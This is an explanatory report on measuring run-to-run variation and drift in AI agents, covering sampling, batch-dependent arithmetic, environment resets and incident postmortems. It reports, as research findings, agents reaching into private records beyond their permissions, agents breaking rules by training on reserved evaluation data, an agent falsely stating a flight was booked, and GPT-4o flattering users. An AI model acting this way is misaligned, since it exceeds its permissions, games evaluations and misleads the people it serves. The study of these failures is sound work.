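# Measuring drift in the behaviour of AI agents, and deciding what to fix first

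## What it means for an agent's behaviour to vary and to drift

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, search databases and pay out money. An agent may act differently when given the same task twice, and its typical behaviour may also drift over weeks as its model, instructions, tools, stored memory and users change. Its operator therefore has to measure how often it does something harmful, determine whether that rate is changing, and decide which failures to fix first.

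The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The definition above is closer to Anthropic's. It has a practical advantage because tool calls leave a record, and people who study an agent's behaviour work mostly from that record.

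Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The model receives this message along with standing instructions, including a rule that the shop refunds damaged goods for thirty days after delivery. It calls a tool to check the customer's identity, then looks up the order, reads the refund policy, refunds 40 dollars and sends a confirmation. The *scaffold* is the software around the model: the standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools, the memory, the settings and the loop that keeps calling the model until the task ends. A *run* is one attempt at the task, from instruction to finish. The *trajectory* is the full record of that run, with the model's text, tool calls and tool results in order.

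Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing, works through a similar refund case in slightly different terms (a run is a "trial", and a scaffold is also a "harness"). Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, as the guide points out, so a new system prompt makes a different agent even if the model stays the same. The guide also separates the trajectory from the outcome, since an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anyone checking refunds therefore needs the payment records as well as the trajectory.

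A *violation* is an action in a trajectory that breaks a stated rule for the agent, whether or not harm follows. Refunding the kettle on day 45 would be one, even if the customer later returned the money. The *violation rate* is the number of violations divided by the number of runs over a stated period.

### Variation, constant flaws and drift

If the shop runs the kettle case again with the same model and scaffold, the trajectory may differ. Lassiter and Bent describe an agent that processes returns by confirming that the item has come back, restocking it and refunding the customer. On some attempts the agent does all three, and on others it only pays the refund. The order can also change. Restocking after the refund may do no harm, but an agent that skips the confirmation can pay for goods the shop never got back. This is *run-to-run variation*, the differences between runs of the same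 agent on the same task when nobody has deliberately changed anything. It comes partly from random choices in the model's output and partly from the machines that serve the model.

Agents' behaviour varies a fair amount between runs of the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, with five runs per task. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, their consistency score for the task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give a score of 1, but four give only 0.36. Every model scored low, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they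 took than in the order they took them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work on question-answering tasks in which agents produced 2.0 to 4.2 different action sequences in every ten runs, and inconsistency predicted failure.

Five failures out of five also score 1, so a consistent agent can be consistently wrong. A permanent defect is harder to recognise when only some runs expose it. Suppose the refund agent misreads the thirty-day rule in 5 of every 1,000 runs of a certain kind of case, in both January and June. An engineer who reruns the case after a complaint will almost certainly see a correct refund, and may dismiss the complaint as a fluke. A manager who hears the same complaint after a spring without complaints may conclude that the agent has got worse. Both would be wrong, because the agent has a *constant flaw*, a defect that has been there since release and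 that shows up in some runs by chance, with the same probability throughout.

*Drift* is a change over time in how an agent typically behaves on comparable tasks, beyond run-to-run variation. Suppose p(t) is the probability of a violation on a given kind of task in month t. If p(t) is strictly between 0 and 1, some runs will contain the violation and others will not. If p(t) stays at the same value above zero, the agent has a constant flaw. If p(t) changes, for example from 5 in 1,000 in January to 15 in 1,000 in June, the agent has drifted. The same agent can vary between runs, have a flaw from the start, and drift as that flaw becomes more common, which is partly why people confuse the three.

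The definition specifies "comparable" because results can change when the tasks change, even if the agent behaves as before. Suppose the agent always mishandles orders paid for with gift cards, and the number of such orders doubles after Christmas. Wrong refunds will rise although the agent treats each kind of order exactly as it did before. Somebody should deal with the problem, but the increase isn't drift. Drift can also be neutral or beneficial. An agent that starts asking customers fewer questions has drifted, and so has one that starts making fewer mistakes.

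A steady violation rate can also hide different patterns. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an accuracy figure cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The gift-card agent fails predictably, so an engineer can find its fault by looking at which orders went wrong. Repeated runs help to tell the patterns apart. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran a set of database tasks three times under identical conditions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, 65 tasks passed every time, 28 failed every time and only 7 had mixed results; with two other models, 21 or 22 tasks had mixed results. Three runs are enough to expose a fault that occurs every time, but they will almost always miss a rare one. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of runs will leave all three clean more than 98% of the time.

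### Other meanings of "drift"

Authors define "drift" differently, mainly in the length of time it covers. The shortest definition involves no change over time. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) defines "baseline behavioural drift" as run-to-run variation, the variability between outputs when the same prompt goes to the same model several times. Nicholson sent each prompt to two small, older models twenty or thirty times. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers was about 24% of the number of runs for one model and 9% for the other. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer was different. The measure counts any difference in wording, so a harmless paraphrase counts as much as a changed decision. The same paper uses "behavioural drift", without "baseline", to mean progressive change over time.

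Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, use the word for something that happens inside a single run: the agent oversteps its permissions because extra access looks useful, with no attacker involved. In their opening example an agent has to draft a follow-up email. It already has the contact record it needs, and it goes on to search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The benchmark contains 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a forbidden action in 57% of runs. (The designers put a shortcut into every task on purpose, so the figure is no estimate for ordinary use.)

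In the terms above, "authorization drift" is a constant flaw that shows in some runs, rather than a change over time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped at nearly the same rate in each of four repeats (standard deviation 0.011), and on mostly the same tasks. It overstepped at least once on 66% of the tasks, and on those tasks it did so in about 86% of runs. An agent that overstepped at random on every task, at the same overall rate, would have done so at least once on well over 90% of them.

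Other authors define drift as change over a long session. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) treats it as an agent's gradual loss of its specified character, such as its voice or the values it should hold under pressure, as a conversation goes on. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) uses the term for progressive degradation over many interactions, measured against the first 20. In Rath's simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in the systems that drifted. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they don't give rates for deployed agents.

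Decline within a session matters, but whether it counts as drift depends on the timescale of the comparison. If an agent loses track of its task after two hours in every session, in January and June alike, an operator who compares those months will find no change. If the agent carries its memory from one session to the next, the decline can accumulate and the operator will find a change. Lassiter and Bent define drift as a progressive deviation from original behaviour, performance, decision-making or intent, which is close to the sense used here but does not require the tasks to be comparable. The most useful question about any claim that an agent "drifts" is which two sets of runs the author compared and how far apart in time they were.

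### Risk, and what one incident can show

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Rabanser and colleagues, following a formulation that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981, calculate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity when one occurs. They score severity as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with 4 low-severity violations per 1,000 runs therefore has a risk of 0.004 × 0.25 = 0.001, the same as an agent with one high-severity violation per 1,000 runs (0.001 × 1). Few operators would consider the two equally acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason, which is that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would look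 respectable on average.

One wrong refund is too little evidence to estimate either the probability of the error or its severity. It shows little more than that the probability is above zero. The underlying rate might be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. In a shop with 20,000 cases a month, the first rate would produce about 200 wrong refunds a month and the second about one every five months, yet the first complaint to reach a manager could look the same at either rate. The incident is also a poor guide to severity. If the agent wrongly paid 40 dollars because it misread a date, the same misreading on another order might cost 4,000 dollars.

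A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Engineers call the second number exposure, and for an agent it may be the number of runs, hours of work or tool calls. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, complain that operators of AI systems rarely record it. They use incident reports without exposure only to classify causes, not to derive rates. In one of these incidents, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The case shows that this kind of failure happens, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many customers asked about those fares and how many of them got the wrong answer.

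### The refund agent in numbers

The shop's refund agent handles 20,000 cases a month and wrongly pays out in 0.5% of them, or 100 a month. The shop's staff can review 400 trajectories a month, which is their *review capacity*. These numbers are fictional, but the kind of failure is realistic. In the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models had far fewer violations overall.

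The staff do not know that the rate is 0.5%. They see complaints, and a customer who receives money by mistake has little reason to complain. A modest test before release might not have warned them either. The customer-service part of that study had 130 runs (26 tasks with five runs each), and a flaw with a 0.5% chance of appearing in each run would not appear in any of the 130 about half the time. If the staff spend their whole review capacity on trajectories picked at random, they will read one case in fifty and come across about two of the month's 100 wrong refunds.

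The staff first need to understand why identical runs of such an agent differ and how its behaviour can shift, with or without an update. They then need a baseline from before release, an estimate of how often harm occurs in live use, and a way to tell a real change from chance. After that, they have to choose which 400 trajectories to read and which failures to fix first, and check that each fix worked.

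## Finding out why identical runs differ

If the refund agent refuses a late claim in one run and pays the same claim in the next, an engineer needs to know where the two runs first differed, and why, before deciding what to repair. The difference can have three causes. The software picks the model's words partly at random, the results of the arithmetic behind those picks change slightly with the load on the server, and the agent's tools may return different results.

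### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the agent has just read a complaint and only two tokens are plausible: "check", with a score of 3, which leads to an order lookup, and "refund", with a score of 1, which leads straight to payment. At a temperature of 1 the agent skips the lookup 11.9% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 1.8% of the time, and at 0.2 about once in 22,000 runs. The formula breaks down at T = 0, so servers treat that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring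 token every time.

A run contains hundreds or thousands of such draws. Even if two runs had a 99% chance of picking the same token at each position, the chance that they would still match after 500 tokens would be under 1%. Most of the resulting differences are harmless changes of wording.

### Arithmetic

Identical requests often give different output even with the temperature at zero, because computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits. Every addition rounds its result, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 each time and ends with 1000. Adding in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, then rounds their sum, 1008, to 1010.

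The order of the additions changes because a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, the software splits it between two processors to keep both busy, which means adding the numbers in pairs. If the batch has four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds them from left to right. With the numbers above, the same row would come to 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one.

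Real rounding errors are far smaller than this, and they matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Suppose "check" scores 2.001 and "refund" scores 2.000. At temperature zero the agent always picks "check", unless a rounding error of 0.002 reverses the order and makes it pick "refund". At a temperature of 1, the same error would change the probabilities by about 0.05 of a percentage point, which is too little to notice.

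The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published this explanation in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one graphics chip (GPU), gives exactly the same result every time. This is evidence against the view of many engineers that outputs vary because a GPU's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will also give the same answers. But a customer sends only one of those requests and doesn't control the others, so the customer's output can vary even though every calculation is repeatable. The shop could send the kettle case at three in the morning and again at noon, change nothing, and get two different trajectories.

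To measure the effect, the company asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and later near-ties between candidate tokens split the answers further. The company then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, with *batch-invariant* ones, which sum each row in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

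### What repeatable arithmetic costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't always divide the work in the fastest way. In Thinking Machines Lab's timing test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the approach later the same month. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that when one request out of eleven needed repeatable output, SGLang's total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415, because it runs the whole batch with the slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues found that the time for one step of generation rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

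Both groups propose methods with less overhead. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to the same size while the model is generating, which keeps the order of the additions the same and cuts the step to 32.6 milliseconds. Gond and colleagues let the server generate at full speed, recheck the tokens in blocks of fixed size, and go back when a token fails the check. This lets an operator accept the slowdown only on requests that need repeatability, such as tests and audits. *EigenAI* (2026) claims an overhead of about 1.8%, but that is the developers' figure for their own system. The tests used different models and hardware, so an operator can't use these numbers to predict the overhead on another system.

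The "deterministic" setting in serving software also doesn't always make results identical. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular server, in two configurations each. On Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four configurations reproduced the model's scores exactly in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes or reuse calculations from an earlier request. Agents create many opportunities for both, because each step sends the model a longer version of the same conversation. Qin and colleagues counted any difference in the raw scores as a failure, though many such differences would never change a token. Their own server passed every comparison but ran slower than the ordinary modes of SGLang and vLLM.

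### The environment

The results an agent gets from its tools can change between runs even if the model behaves identically. Suppose the refund agent looks up a parcel on the carrier's website. If the page shows "in transit" in the morning and "delivered" in the afternoon, the agent is right to act differently. The order database might also be busy, so the lookup times out and the agent carries on with what the customer told it. The agent can also change the environment itself. If the first run refunds the kettle, the second run starts with an order that has already been refunded, which makes it a different task.

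The usual remedy is to rebuild the environment before every run. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 real business applications, which the agents operated through a web browser. Before each run the researchers restored the applications to a stored starting state, with the same software versions, settings and data, and they gave every run the same time limit and step budget. The runs still varied. For four of the models, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher on average than a single attempt. (The best of three will always beat one attempt if results vary at all, so the 8 points show that variation survived the reset, without showing where it came from.)

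Shi and colleagues controlled environmental noise rather than measuring it. The share of an agent's variation that comes from timeouts and changing pages probably depends heavily on its tools, and an operator will have to measure it experimentally.

### How a small difference grows

A model computes each token from the text before it, so once two runs differ by one word, they continue from different texts. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests through a small model, first one at a time and then under ordinary load, with 512 tokens per answer. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but hardly matched again after the first mismatch. The method of comparison may explain part of the later mismatch, because one inserted word shifts everything after it, so two answers can stop lining up even if they mean the same thing.

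For an agent, the difference matters once it reaches a tool call. A changed sentence may lead to a different search, which returns different information, so the two runs then work from different facts. Tool calls can also leave lasting records. In one *SaaS-Bench* task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter a company called Arcturus Digital as a customer in an accounting application. It also entered the name of the company's contact, Elena Vasquez, and the application created an individual customer under her name. The agent attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to that record. Fifty-two steps later, it opened a report that showed the expected balance beside "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" and concluded that the accounts were in order. It lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of the wrong customer type, although the check on the customer record was worth only 1.

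Shi and colleagues also give a simple formula for long tasks. If each of N checks has an independent probability p of passing, all of them pass with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.95 and twelve checks, that is 54%. The formula is only a rough guide because checks can fail together, as they did in the Arcturus case, where one mistake made several fail. When failures cluster like this, more runs pass every check than the formula predicts, and the runs that fail tend to fail several checks.

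### The KTH study

The largest measurement of run-to-run variation in agents is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), from KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, with automated tests that check whether the agent's repair works. They combined three models with two scaffolds and tested each combination at temperature zero and at the model's recommended temperature. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories.

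Published scores for coding agents often come from a single pass through the tasks. In this study, the best and worst of ten passes with the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with standard deviations from 0.7 to 1.8. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, was run in the researchers' own minimal scaffold at its recommended temperature of 1.0. It solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with a low of 28.8% and a high of 32.4%. A developer who changed the prompt and saw the score rise from 29% to 32% could easily be seeing only the variation between passes of an unchanged agent.

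These figures make the agents look steadier than they are, because luck largely cancels out over 500 tasks. It doesn't cancel out for a customer who runs the agent once on one task. In the other scaffold, R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts it would solve 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% every time. So on more than a third of the tasks, five attempts would include both successes and failures.

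Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and in four it rose. Each figure comes from ten runs, so the individual rises could be chance, but the results do not support the common advice to use temperature zero for consistency. The setting also changed how well some agents performed. DeepSWE-preview dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% in the minimal scaffold, while Devstral-2, a larger coding model, stayed at about 64%.

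Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. The median position was within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, it was the 5th token at a temperature of 1.0 and the 56th at a temperature of zero. The split at zero is more informative because random sampling cannot explain it, whereas an early split at 1.0 is not surprising, since there are many ways to begin a sentence.

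Their worked example is a task from Django, a framework for building websites, in which the agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. They diverged at the 94th, where the agent wrote in one run that it would search for the class and in the other that it would check the Django source code. In the first run, it then guessed which file it needed and searched only there. It found the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code, and solved the task.

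The example shows how a difference in wording can lead to a different action. It doesn't establish that the 94th token determined the result, because many later choices in each run could also have gone differently. Testing that would require starting many new runs from each side of the split and comparing how often they fail.

The study's numbers may not apply to other agents. All three models it tested are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and two have only 32 billion parameters. Every task is a coding task. Both scaffolds kept the whole conversation, whereas many working agents compact theirs, replacing older parts with a summary when the text gets too long. The summary is also generated text that can differ between runs, so compaction may well add variation, but Bjarnason and colleagues left that to later work.

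### Fifty-two runs of one task

In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave agents a program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and asked them to improve it. They paired three scaffolds with two open-weight models and ran each pairing 52 times. The score was the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw.

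Among runs that kept to the rules, the standard deviation of scores within a typical pairing was 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. Someone who compared two scaffolds on the same model, with three runs of each, would have picked the weaker one between 28% and 44% of the time. Scoring added almost nothing to this spread. In spot checks, training the same finished program again reproduced its score to within about 0.0002, so the differences arose while the agents worked. The researchers could not hold the hosted servers constant, so they could not tell how much of the spread came from the servers and how much from sampling.

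The finding most relevant to harm is that the finished program broke the task's rules in 10 of the 312 runs, either by training on data reserved for evaluation or by computing features from the batch of flights it was supposed to score. Every run had the same instructions, yet one pairing broke the rules in 5 of its 52 runs while two others never did. Run-to-run variation therefore affects whether an agent follows the rules as well as how good its work is. The seven highest scores in the study all came from these ten runs, so a team that kept the highest-scoring of several attempts would have been quite likely to choose one that broke the rules.

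Bjarnason and colleagues show that variation persists across hundreds of coding problems, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka show what it looks like on a single problem. Neither study tested an agent that deals with customers, so they give the refund shop reason to expect that its agent will vary, but no figure for how much.

### Whether determinism would remove the risk

If the shop made its agent fully repeatable, with fixed random draws, batch-invariant arithmetic and a restored environment, an engineer could rerun a case after a complaint and see the same wrong refund.

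The violation rate might not change. A repeatable agent gives one answer to each exact input, but customers word the same complaint differently. One writes "arrived broken" and another "it came smashed", and when two options are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the agent chooses. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes as slight as spacing, punctuation or capital letters shifted models' performance substantially. Across 20,000 differently worded cases, the shop could still pay about 100 wrong refunds a month. The outcome would then depend on how a customer happened to word the request, instead of varying between runs. A customer who found a wording that worked could also reuse it with the same result, as long as the relevant details of the case stayed the same.

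A repeatable agent can still be consistently wrong. The guarantee that Qin and colleagues give for their server also holds only for one model on one fixed configuration, so it does not cover drift that follows a change of hardware, numerical precision or compiler version.

If the agent is deterministic, running one case a hundred times gives no more information than running it once. To learn how often the agent fails, the shop would have to vary the cases.

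### An order for the diagnosis

The sources of variation can mask one another. If an engineer turns on batch-invariant kernels while the agent samples at a temperature of 1, the runs will still diverge within a few tokens, and it will look as if batching made no difference. It works better to remove one source at a time and leave it out while testing for the next.

1. Compare the inputs. The engineer checks the full text of the first request in both runs, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, stored memory and date. The refund agent applies a thirty-day rule, so a rerun one day later may be a different case.
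2. Fix the environment. Every run gets a fresh copy of the order and payment databases, the same clock, and stored replies from outside services. Stored replies work only as long as the agent makes the calls that somebody recorded, so a resettable copy of a service is better where one exists. If the differences disappear, they came from the tools.
3. Set the temperature to zero, with the environment still fixed. Any remaining differences cannot come from sampling.
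4. Send the requests one at a time with no stored calculations to reuse, or turn on the server's deterministic mode. If the runs now match, the differences came from the serving arithmetic. If they don't, the likely causes are an input that nobody recorded or a gap in the deterministic mode of the kind that Qin and colleagues found.

The sequence of tool calls is the best thing to compare at each stage, because wording differs somewhere in nearly every pair of runs, and violations as rare as the shop's wrong refunds will seldom turn up in 20 runs. Suppose that 12 of 20 ordinary runs depart from the most common sequence of calls, then 11 with the environment fixed, 2 at temperature zero, and none with requests sent one at a time. Sampling clearly accounts for most of the variation, but the drops from 12 to 11 and from 2 to 0 are too small to distinguish from chance.

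The runs at temperature zero are only for finding the cause. Temperature zero can change how well an agent works, as it did for DeepSWE-preview, so the shop should measure its violation rate at the settings it uses when serving customers.

Once the engineer knows the source of the variation, the next step is to find the first tool call that differs between a good run and a bad one. Restarting the agent 20 times from just after each version of that call, in a restored environment, will give some idea of whether the call matters. If the agent usually recovers from the bad call, the cause of the failure is later in the run. If it rarely recovers, the scaffold can block that action, for instance by rejecting any payment until the agent has looked up the delivery date. The block will work whether sampling, rounding or a timeout led to the action.

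An operator who rents a model through a provider's interface can do most of this, but usually cannot control how requests are batched or see which build of the model produced a response. The operator can then measure the variation that remains at temperature zero by repeating runs, but cannot remove it.

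## Tracing a shift to a change in the model, the prompt or the software

The refund agent's behaviour can shift although nobody at the shop has touched it, because the shop rents its model and some of its tools from other companies. Anyone who suspects a shift needs a list of the parts that could have changed:

- The model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A supplier can retrain a model and keep selling it under the same name.
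- The serving hardware and its numerical precision change when a supplier moves requests to different chips or rewrites the software that runs on them.
- Default settings include the temperature and the *reasoning effort*, which controls how long a model works through a problem in writing before it acts.
- The system prompt may gain or lose a line.
- A tool may start returning its results in another format, such as delivery dates with the day before the month.
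- Context handling is the way the scaffold keeps, summarises or deletes parts of the conversation before it calls the model again.

The shop writes its own system prompt and can record changes to its tools, but it learns of new weights or hardware only if the supplier announces them. A company that buys a complete agent, including the scaffold, depends on the supplier to report every change on the list.

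### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the scaffold. These changes also affected two related products, but not the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models directly.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected |
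|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 April to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes worked for so long at high that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a notice in the program, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the high setting and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

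The bug came from a change meant to reduce processing when users resumed idle sessions. A model's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can refer back to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic's servers also cache recently processed text to avoid processing it again, and clear the cache after a period of inactivity. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, its cached text was gone, and deleting the old reasoning once would have left less text to reprocess. The new code instead deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent continued with only its latest block of reasoning, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The deletions also kept the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early.

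In the prompt line, Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added the line when it released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy.

These schedules explain why the complaints looked like a vague general decline. A programmer who set the effort to high by hand and never left a session idle would have noticed no change until 16 April. Another who resumed an old session on 1 April would have had both the lower effort and the bug. On 12 April, neither would have had any of the three problems if they had installed the fixes. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

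The company's tests failed differently in each case. They had detected the effect of lower effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he wrote *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's report, and he estimated that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. He is one heavy user, but a team that tests only new sessions can't find out how many others work the same way.

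The prompt line had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company took the line out. The report gives neither the number of runs nor their spread. In the KTH study, an unchanged agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between passes, so a 3% drop on one evaluation out of several could easily be chance, though the same drop on two models makes that less likely. Removing the line had little downside, so Anthropic could reasonably act on weak evidence.

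Outsiders' measurements are hard to compare with Anthropic's. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, a figure that combined defects, security problems and completed tasks. The article also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Those tests compare two models, so they can't show whether Claude Code declined in March. An audit by Stella Laurenzo, summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, is more relevant. She examined 234,760 tool calls in stored sessions and found that the agent had moved from reading code first towards editing straight away. Lower effort and lost reasoning could each have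 produced that pattern, so the audit is better evidence that behaviour shifted than of what caused the shift.

### Who noticed earlier incidents

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar episode from the year before, caused by faults in the servers rather than the scaffold. From 5 August 2025, 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how requests were spread across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token.

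Users noticed the problem first. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture it, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with a routine change made that day.

The fault in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, was discovered much faster. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the old version. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because its formal tests looked good and a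 small group of users had liked the update. It had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice.

The update reached ChatGPT's users within two days and changed the general tone of conversation, which is probably why it took only two more days to recognise. The faults at Anthropic affected small, changing groups of users and took weeks to find.

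Complaints can also increase when the system hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that rated both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. People had become harder to satisfy, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A shop that sees more complaints should therefore have reviewers compare old and new answers side by side, without telling them which is which. Rising standards matter less for wrong refunds, because reviewers can check a refund against the thirty-day rule.

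### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Users had similar suspicions about ChatGPT in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models ChatGPT then used. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%. News outlets covered the result, including Fortune in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...* (Confino, 2023).

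*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique published soon afterwards, points out that every number in the test was prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argue that the model's usual guess had changed, and that neither version could tell primes from composites.

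Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June version still called almost everything composite, which is right about half the time on a balanced set. The March version could not have reached 84% by always giving the same answer. The disagreement probably comes from the choice of composites, since the critics excluded numbers with any factor below 30, while most composites picked at random can be divided by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently recognise some of these easier ones. It also wrote out its steps, as the prompt asked, in answers that averaged 638 characters. The June version left out the steps, and its answers averaged 4 characters.

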